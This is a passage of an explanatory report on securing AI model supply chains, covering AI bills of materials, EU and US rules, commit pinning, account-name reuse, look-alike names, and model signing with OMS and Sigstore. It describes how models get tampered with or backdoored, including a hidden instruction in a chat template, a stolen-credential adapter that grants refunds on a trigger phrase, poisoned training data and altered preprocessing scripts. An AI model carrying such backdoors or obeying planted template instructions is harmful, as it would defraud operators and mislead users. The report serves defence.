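The main objection to these lists is that they contain only what their author declares. The author may not have the information, like the Tajik lab that had kept no record of one adapter's training data. The author may also lie. The account that published the timdedid models could have attached a list that correctly named the Qwen parent and the license but left out the instruction hidden in the template.

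The usual safeguard is to put each file's digest in its entry and have the author sign the whole list, so that nobody can attach a good model's list to a bad one or edit the list later without detection. The G7 elements include both digests and a signature. AIBoMGen, one of the tools that Erfan and colleagues review, writes the list while the model is training, adds digests and signs the result, so the list doesn't depend on someone's memory months later.

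The reply answers only part of the objection, because a contractor who does not know that someone slipped extra examples into the training data can still sign a false account of that data in good faith. Signing still provides a named party to hold responsible, which helps somewhat when the signer is a contractor but very little when it is an anonymous account on a registry.

An operator that writes its own bill of materials has no reason to lie about which files it runs, so its list is easier to trust than a supplier's. The operator can compute a digest for every file on its server and look for any that aren't on the list, which would expose an adapter that somebody added without approval. Most of the security benefit probably comes from this kind of list, which can draw on suppliers' lists for some of its information.

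The G7 group acknowledges that a list does not protect anyone by itself, and it wants operators to connect their lists to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. That should work well for the libraries that the shop's skill depends on, but it will do little for the contractor's adapter, which is private and so unlikely to appear in any public database of known flaws.

### What the law requires

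As of December 2026, the EU does not yet require software makers in general to keep an SBOM, but it will in about a year. The Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), will require manufacturers of hardware and software for the EU market to draw up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format. It must cover at least a product's top-level dependencies, meaning the components the product uses directly. According to *Software bill of materials (SBOM)*, an online glossary entry on the Act, manufacturers need not publish the list but must give it to market regulators on reasoned request.

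The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* timeline gives December 11, 2027 as the date the law applies in full. Manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting since September 11, 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). That duty also covers older products. The rest of the law will generally apply to a product already on the market only if its maker substantially modifies it after the 2027 date, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*.

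The shop may not fall under the Act. The law firm Orrick reports in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) that the Commission's guidance distinguishes software products from services merely provided remotely. A shop that runs an assistant on its own website looks more like a service provider. A company that sold the same assistant for other shops to install would probably be a manufacturer, and the adapter would seem to belong on its list of components, although the clause on SBOMs does not mention models.

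The EU's AI Act has its own documentation duties, which are stricter for "high-risk" systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. They now start on December 2, 2027, for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The regulation also simplified documentation for smaller firms, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. An assistant that looks up orders is very unlikely to count as high-risk.

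For companies that fall under those rules, one list may serve several purposes. Morgan Lewis, in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), finds that the G7 elements overlap with the technical documentation that the AI Act requires of high-risk providers. Rajbahadur and colleagues checked SPDX 3.0 against the Act's articles on registering high-risk systems and testing them in real conditions. Its fields could represent 13 of the 14 kinds of information, but had no explicit way to record who took part in the testing.

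US law is narrower. Since March 2023, makers of "cyber devices," a class of medical devices, have had to include an SBOM when they apply for approval. For software that federal agencies buy, the White House budget office dropped its mandatory supplier attestations in January 2026 and left agencies to judge the risk themselves. The law firm Morgan Lewis still expects requests for AI bills of materials to become more common, through contracts, insurance questionnaires and procurement rules. A shop that sells to large companies may therefore have to produce one for a customer before any regulator requires it.

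## Fetching exactly the files that were chosen

The shop's list records a digest for the adapter, but a server that downloads the adapter by name may never check the list. On Hugging Face, a model's name combines an account name and a model name, as in example-contractor/support-adapter. Whoever controls the account can change the files under that name at any time.

### Names and fixed references

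Hugging Face stores each model as a Git repository, which keeps earlier versions of the files as well as the current one. Git computes the identifier of each saved version, or commit, from the files and their history. A branch is a label that moves to the newest commit whenever someone uploads. A tag, such as "v3", usually stays on one commit, but the owner can move it.

According to Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub*, the standard download function takes the latest version of the main branch unless the caller specifies another branch, a tag or a commit. A commit needs its full-length identifier, as the seven-character short form does not work. Pinning means requesting a specific commit, or checking a digest, so that the server accepts only the files someone chose.

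| What the server relies on | Example | Who can change the files it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Account and model name | example-contractor/support-adapter | Anyone who can upload to the account, or who later acquires its name |
| Branch | main | The same people |
| Tag | v3 | The same people, by moving the tag |
| Commit | aaaaaa | Only the registry, by sending the wrong files |
| Digest that the server computes itself | a94f… | Nobody, because a changed file fails the comparison |

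Publishers often change the files behind a name for ordinary reasons. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (2025) sorted more than 16,200 commits to language models on Hugging Face into 15 types, including changes to data loading and model structure. Commit messages can be unhelpful. One mentioned only an update to the weight file, and the two researchers who read it at first disagreed about the type of change.

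### One adapter, fetched by name and by commit

Suppose the contractor uploads version 3 of the adapter to a private repository as commit aaaaaa. The shop downloads it, tests it for a week and approves it. A month later someone steals the contractor's upload credentials and replaces the weights with a version that approves refunds for anyone who uses an odd phrase. That upload becomes commit bbbbbb, and the main branch now points to it.

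The next morning the shop adds a server. If the startup script requests the adapter by name, the server looks up the main branch, finds bbbbbb and loads the thief's file without an error. The older servers keep running version 3 until they restart, so until then the refund trick works only for customers who reach the new server.

If the script requests commit aaaaaa, the new server gets version 3, which is still in the repository's history. The thief cannot make that identifier point to other files, since different files would produce a different identifier. The thief could delete the whole repository, but then the download would fail and the server would not start, which is much better for the shop than a server that gives away refunds.

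Even with a commit pin, the shop still relies on Hugging Face to send the right files. It can remove that reliance by computing each file's digest after the download and comparing it with the list. It should check the settings file as well as the weights, because the settings control the adapter's strength and name its base model. The OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS) puts the digests of every file in a model folder under one signature, so the shop doesn't have to collect them one at a time.

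Hugging Face's software also leaves some evidence on the machine that downloaded the files. *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* explains that the local cache records the latest commit it has seen for each branch, stores files under their own hashes and keeps old versions until the user deletes them. An older server that had fetched both versions would therefore still hold the approved adapter, while the new server would have only the thief's.

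The contractor can make the theft harder by not storing a secret in its automated build system. According to Hugging Face's *Changelog*, publishers have been able to upload from such a system without one since June 8, 2026.

### Account names that change hands

An attacker may be able to replace a model without stealing anything. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) reported for Unit 42 that the name of a deleted Hugging Face account became available again. A stranger could register it and publish a different model at the old address. Any software that fetched the model by name would then receive the stranger's files.

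Whether users notice depends on what happened to the original model. If it disappeared with the account, downloads fail until someone claims the name, so users may notice. If the owner first transferred the model to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests to the new address and downloads keep working. Once a stranger registers the old name, the redirect stops and users receive the stranger's model without interruption. A company could create this situation by accident when it absorbs another and tidies up its old accounts.

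Saraf and Balassiano tested the problem on two cloud platforms with their own harmless demonstrations, which they then removed. They do not describe any criminal use of it.

| Where | What they found | Change they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Google Vertex AI | The catalog offered several models whose authors had deleted their accounts, and a replacement ran the researchers' code | Google scans daily for such models and blocks their deployment |
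| Microsoft Azure AI Foundry | The same, and the researchers gained the permissions of the machine serving the model | None |
| Kaggle, a data science site owned by Google | Several models at risk | None |
| Open-source projects | Thousands of code repositories that referred to reusable names | None |
| Hugging Face | Anyone could register a deleted account's name | None |

Google's scans began after Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025. They protect customers who deploy through Vertex AI, but not a shop whose own script fetches models directly from Hugging Face. Saraf and Balassiano's findings, published in September 2025, state that the risk still existed.

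Little has been published about this since then. In *How to change your username*, a mid-2026 thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user searched the company's documentation and found a promise that old addresses redirect when an owner renames or transfers a single repository, but nothing about what happens to an organization's old name when the whole organization is renamed. Hugging Face may have protections it has not described, but an operator should assume that old names can still be reused.

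GitHub, the largest host of software source code, has a partial defense. GitHub's *Renaming an organization* explains that others can claim an organization's old name, but GitHub permanently retires the combined owner and repository name of heavily used public projects, such as those with more than 100 clones in the week before the change. A similar rule on Hugging Face would protect popular models, but the contractor's adapter has only one customer and would fall far below any such threshold.

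Pinning by commit protects against name reuse as well as the thief, because a stranger who takes over the name can't supply different files under the old commit identifier. Saraf and Balassiano also recommend searching code for model names in unexpected places, such as default settings and comments, and keeping a checked copy of the model in storage the operator controls. That copy also keeps the model available if the original disappears. Adapters and 4-bit copies are small enough to store cheaply.

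### Look-alike names

Pinning does not help someone who picked the wrong account. *ConfuGuard* (Jiang, Çakar and colleagues, 2025) examined misleading names on six registries, including Hugging Face. When a name includes the publisher's account, an attacker can copy the model's name exactly and imitate only the account. One flagged example used "facebook-llama" in place of Meta's real account, "meta-llama". The imitation would look plausible to anyone who remembers that Meta used to be called Facebook.

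Their detector compares names and then checks other package information, such as documentation and maintainers. It wrongly flagged harmless packages 13% of the time, compared with 77% for earlier methods. Analysts at a security company confirmed 301 attacks that it found in its first three months of use, across all the registries they monitored.

Deceptive names are harder to detect for models than for ordinary software packages. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023) points out that existing detectors look for small changes to a package's name as a warning sign. Small differences between model names are normal because publishers use them to mark sizes and versions, as with Qwen2 and Qwen3. As of 2023, the study could not identify any incident involving a deceptively named model.

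Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* reported accounts posing as Facebook, Visa, SpaceX, Hyatt, Ericsson, T-Mobile and 23andMe. Several of these accounts hosted models with malicious code. Hugging Face can verify an organization and show a badge on its page, but Protect AI noted that a program downloading a model had no way to detect the badge.

An exact match with a famous name proves little about who owns an account. In May 2025, developers of Debian, a free operating system, wondered who owned the "debian" organization on Hugging Face. Kastner (2025), in *Anyone know who as claimed the Debian organization on HF?*, could not join it with an address from the project's own domain, concluded that nobody had linked it to that domain, and created a temporary organization called "DebianOrg." Anyone going by the name alone would have trusted the wrong organization. It is safer to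 follow a link from the publisher's own website.

### The base model under the adapter

An adapter's settings file usually identifies its base model by account and model name. Unless the operator also specifies a revision, the software fetches the current version of that model. The assistant's behavior can therefore change even if the adapter passes every digest check.

In the LoRA formula, W' = W + BA, the adapter supplies only BA. If the publisher replaces the base weights W with new weights V, the server computes V + BA, which differs from the approved result by V − W. For example, if one entry of W is 0.50 and the adapter adds −0.20, the approved result is 0.30. If the same entry of V is 0.10, the result is −0.10. The adapter was trained with the old value, and nobody has tested it with the new one.

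An innocent update to a base model will probably just make the answers worse, but a malicious one affects every adapter that uses the base. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) studied 16,977 models on Hugging Face that had been flagged as vulnerable. Of these, 3,765 declared a parent or base model, and 57 had a parent that was itself flagged. The study also found that 136 flagged models had served as the base for 419 others. The flagged model with the most children was YOLO11, a popular image-recognition model from Ultralytics. These numbers are small, and a flag does not establish an attack. But the study counts only declared relationships, so it misses derived models whose publishers did not name a parent.

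The shop therefore has to pin both the adapter and the 4-bit copy it runs on. Pinning the copy by commit also pins the chat template inside it, the part that Mir2k replaced. If the shop pinned only the adapter, the outside account could still change most of the weights used for every answer.

### Which registry a file came from

Many companies keep approved files in a private registry, and their software may search both that registry and a public one. If both have a package with the same name, the software may choose the public version, a problem called dependency confusion. McCann (2026), in *Cryptographic Registry Provenance*, reports that in 2021 the researcher Alex Birsan used it to get test code into Apple, Microsoft, PayPal and more than 30 other organizations.

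The usual defense is to configure the software to look in the right place, but a mistake in the configuration produces no warning, and the installed file contains no proof of which registry supplied it. A publisher's signature doesn't prove this either, because if a publisher signs a file once and uploads it to two registries, both copies have the same signature.

McCann proposes that registries sign files too. After the publisher signs a package, the registry checks that signature, confirms that the publisher may use the account name, and adds its own signature. The customer records in advance the registry's key and the account names that only that registry may supply, and the installer rejects anything else. In McCann's tests on small packages, checking took one or two milliseconds.

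The proof that this stops dependency confusion assumes that attackers cannot steal the registry's key, and the design has no way to revoke a stolen one. A customer also has to trust the key it receives on first contact. The design does not cover look-alike names.

npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, already does part of this. Its public registry signs packages so that users can detect tampering by a mirror or proxy, according to npm's *About registry signatures*, although McCann's comparison lists npm as having no registry signature. The check isn't automatic. npm's *Verifying registry signatures* describes it as a separate command that users run after installing. The signature also doesn't identify every server that relayed the package. For example, JFrog's storage product passes on npm's signature when it relays a package, according to JFrog's *npm Client Implications for npm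 Audit Signatures*.

A registry signature would be most useful to the shop if the shop kept the contractor's adapter in a private registry and wanted proof that a server had not fetched a public file of the same name. The signature would not show whether the file was safe, since Hugging Face would have signed the fake Privacy Filter just as it would the real one.

### What pinning costs and misses

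Pinning also keeps a server from receiving repairs. An operator who had pinned the Tajik lab's copy with the missing layers would keep loading it even after the lab uploaded a working one. Someone has to watch for new commits, find out what changed, test the new version and update the pin. A serving platform can reject unpinned modules, but it cannot do this work.

For ordinary software, the benefit of pinning may not justify the effort. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025) studied npm and found that pinning a project's direct dependencies gives limited protection, if any, when those packages fetch the latest versions of their own dependencies. Pinning the indirect dependencies too protects a maintainer better but requires reviewing far more updates. The study suggests that the community could do better by pooling resources to pin 20 to 100 carefully selected packages.

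That discouraging result applies to the shop's agent skill if its script uses outside libraries. It applies much less to models, because an adapter usually depends on one base model and the shop can pin both. Updating two pins a few times a year seems like little work to rule out silent replacement.

A pin also keeps a bad file in place. Jiang and colleagues looked at 240 malicious npm packages with misleading names and found that 32 (13.3%) turned harmful five days or more after release. Someone who had pinned an early version of one of those would have been safe. The other 208 turned harmful sooner, most on the first day, so a pin would probably have preserved the malware. Likewise, if someone slipped bad examples into the support tickets before the contractor's adapter was trained, the backdoor is already in commit aaaaaa, and the pin will deliver it to every new server.

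## Signing modules and verifying the signatures

With a pin, every server gets the files the shop first chose, but the pin does not show that the contractor made them. If a thief had replaced the adapter before the shop's first download, the shop would have tested, approved and pinned the thief's version. The shop could telephone the contractor and compare digests. This is reasonable for one adapter but tedious for a company with dozens of suppliers. A signature lets software make the same comparison.

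### Signing without a permanent key

Traditionally, a publisher who wants to sign software creates a secret key, guards it for years and tells everyone which public key goes with it. Many publishers manage this badly. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that problems with public keys, such as keys that had expired or could not be found, caused over 99% of the signing failures in 2023 on PyPI and Maven Central, the main registry for Java software.

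Sigstore lets a publisher use an existing account instead of a permanent key. The contractor would sign the adapter like this:

1. The contractor logs in to an identity provider, a service such as Google or GitHub that confirms who a user is. The provider issues a token, which is a short digital statement of the contractor's identity.
2. The signing tool creates a new pair of keys for this one occasion. The private key makes signatures, and the public key lets other people check them.
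3. The tool sends the token and the public key to Sigstore's certificate authority, which issues a certificate linking that key to the contractor's identity. The certificate is valid only for long enough to sign one model.
4. The tool signs with the private key, which then has no further use.
5. The signature and certificate go into a public transparency log, which returns a proof that it holds the entry.
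6. The contractor publishes the signature, the certificate and the proof with the adapter.

An automated build system can also sign, and the certificate then names the system's workflow instead of a person.

By the time the shop checks the adapter, the certificate will have expired, perhaps months earlier. The signature remains good because the log entry shows that the contractor signed while the certificate was valid. The log also helps the contractor spot misuse, since a file signed by someone who broke into the contractor's account would appear there under the contractor's name. A company can use the log to see when a rogue insider releases models as if the company had signed them, but only if somebody there is watching it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* overstates this by saying that the log stops such releases.

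The log lets anyone see that the contractor signed something and when, although not the adapter itself. A contractor with secretive clients might therefore prefer another method.

### One signature for a whole folder

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025) presents OMS, a format that puts every file in a model folder under one signature. OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group.

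The signing tool computes a digest for each file and lists the file names and digests in a manifest. It then signs the manifest, with Sigstore or another method, and saves the result as a separate file distributed with the model. Signing doesn't change the model's own files, so it works with any model format. To verify the model folder, the user's tool checks the signature on the manifest, computes new digests of the files on disk and compares them with the listed ones. Verification fails if any digest doesn't match.

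The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, recommends OMS in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). CoSAI argues that if publishers signed each file separately, the files could get out of sync, and users would have to fetch and check many signatures. With a manifest, a computer can hash several files (compute their digests) at once. A user who downloads only one of several formats in a repository can also check only the files in that format.

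Hashing takes a small operator little time. At one gigabyte per second, a 160 MiB adapter takes about a sixth of a second, the shop's 4 GB copy takes four seconds, and a 1 TB model takes about 17 minutes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes using graphics chips to hash terabyte-scale models.

### A changed settings file

Suppose the contractor signs the folder of four files for version 3 of the adapter. Before the folder reaches the shop, someone edits the settings file to make the adapter four times as strong, which could badly distort the assistant's answers. As before, the digests are made up.

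| File | Digest in the signed manifest | Digest of the file the shop received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter weights | a94f… | a94f… | Match |
| Adapter settings | 3d07… | c852… | Mismatch |
| Tokenizer settings | 6be1… | 6be1… | Match |
| Model card | f210… | f210… | Match |

A shop that checked only the weights would miss the change. With OMS, verification fails for the whole folder, and the mismatch shows which file to inspect.

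The attacker could try to hide the edit by putting the new digest in the manifest, but then the contractor's signature would no longer match the manifest. Deleting the settings file's entry would fail for the same reason. Adding a fifth file would be harder to detect, because the four listed files would still match. CoSAI suggests that registries could reject a model containing files that its manifest doesn't list. The shop should do the same, since loading software may use a file simply because it is in the folder.

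The attacker could also throw away the contractor's signature and sign the altered folder with another account. Every digest would then match, and the signature would be valid.

### Whose signature it is

A successful check shows that a particular party signed these exact files, which is useful only if that is the party the shop expected. Anyone with an account at a suitable identity provider can get a Sigstore certificate, so the people behind the fake Privacy Filter could have put a valid signature on their malware.

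The verifier therefore has to supply the expected identity. For a Sigstore signature, the OMS tool asks for the identity, such as an email address or a build workflow, and the provider that confirmed it. The provider matters because a careless one might issue a token for somebody else's address. The shop should take the contractor's identity from the contract and the laboratory's from its own website. It should not copy an identity from the registry page that hosts the files, because an impostor would put its own identity there.

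CoSAI advises checking the signer against a written policy before checking the files. The policy can also include rules unrelated to signatures, such as a ban on pickle files.

Even a genuine signature can come from a different party than the user expects. NVIDIA's announcement of signing in its model catalog shows a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 with a "Signed" badge. The signature is NVIDIA's, so it establishes that NVIDIA published that copy. Someone who wants to know whether the weights are Meta's has to trust NVIDIA, which most people probably would.

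An impostor can also leave out the signature, which looks normal because most models have none. Signing protects a publisher's name only if users know that the publisher signs everything and refuse unsigned files that carry its name. Signing eliminates the risk of a malicious registry altering a model only for users who verify against the right identity and stop when the check fails, although CoSAI claims that it eliminates this risk "completely".

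Signatures also give little protection against a publisher who was dishonest from the start. Mir2k could have signed its later chat templates as easily as its first ones, and a user who checked only the signer would have accepted the switch.

Google, which helped write the signing tool, notes that even when the publisher is honest, the assurance a signature gives depends on a trustworthy training system. Signing early helps a little. CoSAI recommends signing the model at the end of training as well as at publication, because an insider could alter it in between.

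### Files left outside the signature

Some publishers sign a model's weights but not the smaller text files around them. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (August 2026) tested what an attacker could do with the unsigned files. They altered the scripts that prepare a model's input and format its output, and the settings those scripts read, but left the weights, training data and users' prompts unchanged. The changes were harmless stand-ins, such as an added banner or disclaimer.

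The method worked on all fifteen systems Arif and colleagues tried, which included open models, commercial ones and models that also handle images. In the five systems they examined most closely, the altered output appeared in 91% to 100% of cases. When the signature covered the weights but not the scripts and settings, the altered output still appeared in 75% to 82%. Signing the weights does not touch the altered files, so it is hard to see why it would reduce the effect. Arif and colleagues attribute such differences to how the outputs were displayed and parsed, so the drop should not count as partial protection.

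Arif and colleagues conclude that a signature over the whole bundle, including scripts and settings, blocks tampering with these files by design. The check has to cover the files the system uses when it answers, because someone could edit a script after it was checked at download. The researchers also built a small filter that compares the running script with a trusted digest, refuses to run the script if it has changed, and records the result.

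The operator needs a trusted clean copy to compare against, but Arif and colleagues acknowledge that many open-source projects do not supply one. The attacker they describe takes a good model, alters the files around it and uploads the result to a public site, where people mistake it for the official release. Whole-bundle signing stops that attacker only if users check for the original publisher's signature, since the attacker could also sign the altered bundle.

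No single supplier provides everything in the shop's bundle. The contractor's signature covers the adapter. The outside account hasn't signed its 4-bit copy, but a signature would cover that copy and the chat template inside it. No supplier can sign the system prompt, which the shop wrote, or vouch for the combination. The shop can do this itself by putting the approved 4-bit copy, adapter, prompt and skill in one folder and signing the folder with OMS. Its servers then need to check for only one identity, the shop's own, and verification fails if any part changes.

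### Copies and merged adapters

CoSAI says that whoever fine-tunes, quantizes or otherwise alters a model should sign the result as a new model. If the shop merges the adapter into the base model, for example, it has to sign the merged weights itself. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* points out that the signing repeats at every stage of a model's life, which burdens companies that update their models often.

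The outside account could sign its 4-bit copy, but the signature would show only who published the copy, not that it was faithfully made from the laboratory's model. Liu and Tsai (2026) explain in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that someone who tampers with a model while quantizing it can sign the result just as validly as an honest person could. The laboratory's signature is still useful to a shop that quantizes the model itself, because the shop can verify the original files before it starts and then sign its own copy.

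### Keys, certificates and closed networks

OMS also accepts signatures made with ordinary keys or certificates. According to OpenSSF, the hashing and the signature format are the same in each case, so a company can change its signing method without creating a new kind of manifest.

| Method | What the publisher must protect | What the verifier needs | Use on a closed network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Sigstore | An account or a build system | The expected identity and its provider | Signing needs the internet |
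| Private Sigstore | The company's accounts and its own Sigstore servers | The same, plus trust in the company's servers | Works, but the company must run the servers |
| Key pair | A private key | The matching public key | Works with no outside service |
| Certificate from a company authority | A private key and the authority that issues certificates | The authority's root certificate | Works, and large companies often have an authority already |

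Google recommends Sigstore as the default because most developers do not want to store keys and replace stolen ones. CoSAI gives a similar reason and cites the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, in which attackers managed to sign malicious software. Someone who steals a long-lived key can keep signing until the owner notices and every user stops trusting that key.

With Sigstore, the contractor has no long-lived signing key to steal, but anyone who controls the contractor's account can still sign as the contractor. This risk seems preferable to that of a stolen key, since accounts can use a second login factor and misuse appears in a public log.

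Keys and company certificates make more sense on a network with no internet connection, such as in a hospital or at a military site. Verifying a Sigstore signature there is possible in principle, because the certificate and the log's proof come with the model, but someone has to bring in Sigstore's own public keys and keep them current. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes signing with an ordinary key, where the verifier checks the signature with the public key of a party it already trusts. The shop and the contractor could exchange that key in person. For two companies that know each other and share one adapter, this is probably the easiest method.

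### Which publishers sign models

NVIDIA was the first large adopter of OMS. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA has used OMS since March 2025 to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalog. It uses company certificates instead of public Sigstore, and it instructs customers to download the certificate from the same service that supplies the models. An attacker who controlled that service could replace both, so customers should save the certificate once, confirm it through a separate channel and reuse it.

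OpenSSF's *Case Study* (July 2025) described a prototype on Kaggle. Authors uploaded models in the usual way, and the site signed each one automatically under the uploader's Kaggle identity, verified the signature and showed the result on the model's page. Authors didn't have to learn a new tool, but a thief who took over an author's account would get the same automatic signature. Models from an account spoofing Meta would also have valid signatures, so users would still need to read the name closely, although OpenSSF says they would no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta.

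On October 30, 2025, the AI company Cohere announced in *Securing AI supply chains* that it had introduced signing for all of its Command models on Hugging Face. A publisher can upload a signature like any other file, so it does not need to wait for a registry to build a signing feature.

Hugging Face's own signing feature is older and weaker. Its *Signing commits with GPG* explains that Git does not check who wrote a commit, so anyone who can upload to a repository can put another person's name on a change. A publisher can prevent this by signing commits with GPG, a long-established signing program that uses permanent keys, and giving Hugging Face the public key. The site then marks each commit "Verified" or "Unverified," or shows no status if it is unsigned. The signature also covers the files, because Git computes a commit's identifier from them.

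Outsiders cannot easily repeat the check behind Hugging Face's "Verified" mark. In *Location of Public GPG Keys*, an undated thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user asked where to find publishers' public keys and learned that the site did not publish them. The user had found that checking a commit locally could give a different result from the website's. Someone who relies on the mark is therefore trusting Hugging Face, even though a signature is most valuable when the registry itself might have been broken into.

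The newer way of uploading from a build system without a stored secret does not fill this gap. Hugging Face can confirm which system is uploading, but its *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) mentions no signature that a downloader could check.

Verification has lagged behind signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found in July 2026 that publishers such as NVIDIA sign their models, but that checking signatures when a server downloads a model was still a manual step. The closest thing to automatic checking was an add-on, included in a Red Hat product, that verifies models for servers an administrator has labeled.

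### Signing rates across registries

*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* counted signatures on files, versions or commits, depending on what each registry lets people sign. These are its figures for 2023.

| Registry | Share with a signature | Share of those signatures that were valid |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub, for packaged server software | 1.0% | 100% |
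| PyPI | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | 0.1% | 23.9% |

On Hugging Face, about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits were signed, and only 296 of those signatures were valid. The researchers could not find out why the rest failed because Hugging Face declined to share the public keys. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) had earlier found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories. Both counts predate OMS, and there appears to be no published count of OMS signatures across the site.

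Maven Central stands out because it requires signatures. This requirement affected signing much more than publicity about attacks did. Neither the SolarWinds attack nor the government orders that followed it had a discernible effect on signing in any of the four registries. All signatures on Docker Hub were valid because its signing tool will not upload a bad one. The study also found that outside Maven Central, a package with one signed release was about 40 times as likely as average to have later releases signed, although publishers who sign once presumably care more about security to begin with.

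The shop cannot impose rules on Hugging Face, but it can write a signing requirement into the contractor's contract. A tool that cannot produce invalid signatures would also save both companies some trouble.

Signing is still uncommon for ordinary software in 2026. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, found signed build statements on the latest versions of only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages in npm, PyPI, RubyGems and crates.io (the Rust registry), depending on the registry. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reports much higher figures, with Sigstore-style signatures on at least one release of 43% of npm packages and 40% of PyPI packages. The results are compatible because Santos-Grueiro sampled packages that release regularly, while Solarin and colleagues looked at whole registries, which include many abandoned projects. An operator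 who uses popular, active software will therefore find signatures far more often than the lower figures suggest.

### Trouble with the tools

Sigstore's main advantage was supposed to be easier signing. Kalu, Tran and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* by reading public complaints about five systems that link signatures to identities: Sigstore, Notary v2, OpenPubKey, Keyfactor and HashiCorp Vault. They collected about 3,900 discussions from the projects' GitHub pages, dated November 2021 to November 2025. Two analysts developed a classification scheme. A language model then applied it to the full set, after its labels for which discussions in a test sample concerned usability closely matched those of people.

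About three quarters of the discussions (2,965) involved a usability problem. The most common complaint was a missing feature, followed by confusing behavior or documentation. The trouble occurred in command-line tools in 19.4% of cases and in policy and configuration in 14.8%. Verification accounted for 6.8% overall, but for 17.5% in Cosign, Sigstore's main signing program. Kalu and colleagues conclude that these systems reduce the work of managing keys but move the difficulty elsewhere, especially to configuration and verification.

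Some of the complaints concern checking the signer's identity, the step that makes a signature meaningful. One user reported that Cosign's verification instructions left out the required options for the signer's identity and the identity provider. In Notation, the signing tool of Notary v2, a general error message did not show that the signer's identity failed to match the policy. An engineer who sees only "verification failed" may suspect a fault in the tool and turn the check off.

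The complaints do not measure how often users run into trouble, because people seldom file a report when everything works. Almost half of the usability discussions came from Vault. It is a general system for storing secrets, so many of its problems have little to do with signing software.

Monthly complaints fell by roughly 4% to 5% a month for Sigstore's three main components and by 3% for Notation. They rose by about 4% a month for OpenPubKey and showed no clear change for Keyfactor's two projects. Complaints could have fallen because the tools improved or because there were fewer new users, and the study's data cannot show which. OMS uses Sigstore's machinery, so it should benefit from any improvement there, but the OMS tool was not one of the five systems studied.

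### When the signer appears to change

A supplier's recorded identity will eventually change, and most changes are innocent. Santos-Grueiro tested a rule that raises an alert whenever a package's full signing identity changes. It raised alerts for 75.8% of the packages with at least two Sigstore-style signatures, largely because a build system's certificate names the branch or version tag as well as the project, so releases tagged v3 and v4 have different full identities. If the contractor signs from a build system, the shop should record the project and workflow and decide which branches or tags are acceptable, or its staff will soon start ignoring the alerts.

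A rule can also check for missing evidence. In November 2025, pnpm, a program that installs JavaScript packages, added an optional setting that refuses a release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier one. The setting is meant to stop attackers who steal a maintainer's password or upload token and publish by hand, bypassing the project's usual build system. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of axios, a widely used library, from its lead maintainer's stolen account.

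Santos-Grueiro found that the setting blocked 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages, 14 of them because of a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand for an older version of a package. It was impossible to distinguish a recent fix of this kind from an attack using the records alone. The setting could have helped with only 17.5% of the attacked packages, because the others had no earlier release with stronger evidence to compare against. It flagged 17 malicious releases, but the attackers could have got 15 of them past it by adding evidence, since the rule ranks the kind of evidence and does not check who signed it. A shop that specifies the identity it expects has a stricter check, but an attacker who takes over the contractor's build system would still pass it.

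Waiting to install releases worked better than the evidence rule against these attacks. A strict rule against installing anything less than a day old would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed.

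## Recording how a module was made

The shop can tell from the signature on the support adapter who approved the file, but not which tickets the contractor trained on, which revision of the base model the training started from, or whose machine did the work. The Tajik lab had lost track of what went into one of its own adapters and could still have signed it. A supplier has to record these details while the training runs. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody can regenerate a training log afterwards, whereas a company could regenerate the log of an ordinary software build.

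### What an in-toto statement contains

Software projects already share a format for such records, developed by a project called in-toto. Its *Statement layer specification* defines a statement as having a subject, a predicate type and a predicate. The subject is the file or files the statement is about, each with its digest. The predicate type labels the kind of claim, such as a build record or the results of a security scan. The predicate holds the details, which in a build record include the input files, the step that turned them into the output and the machine that ran it. The issuer then signs the statement. The in-toto project also maintains ready-made predicate types, so suppliers don't each have to invent their own.

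Software matches a statement to a file by digest alone, so renaming the adapter doesn't separate it from its record, and giving another file the adapter's name doesn't attach the record to that file. Digests also link one record to the next. If the adapter's record lists a training file with the digest 81d0…, the shop can look for another statement about 81d0…, which might record who prepared the tickets. The shop can follow the digests back to the original sources if every step has a statement.

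### The SLSA levels

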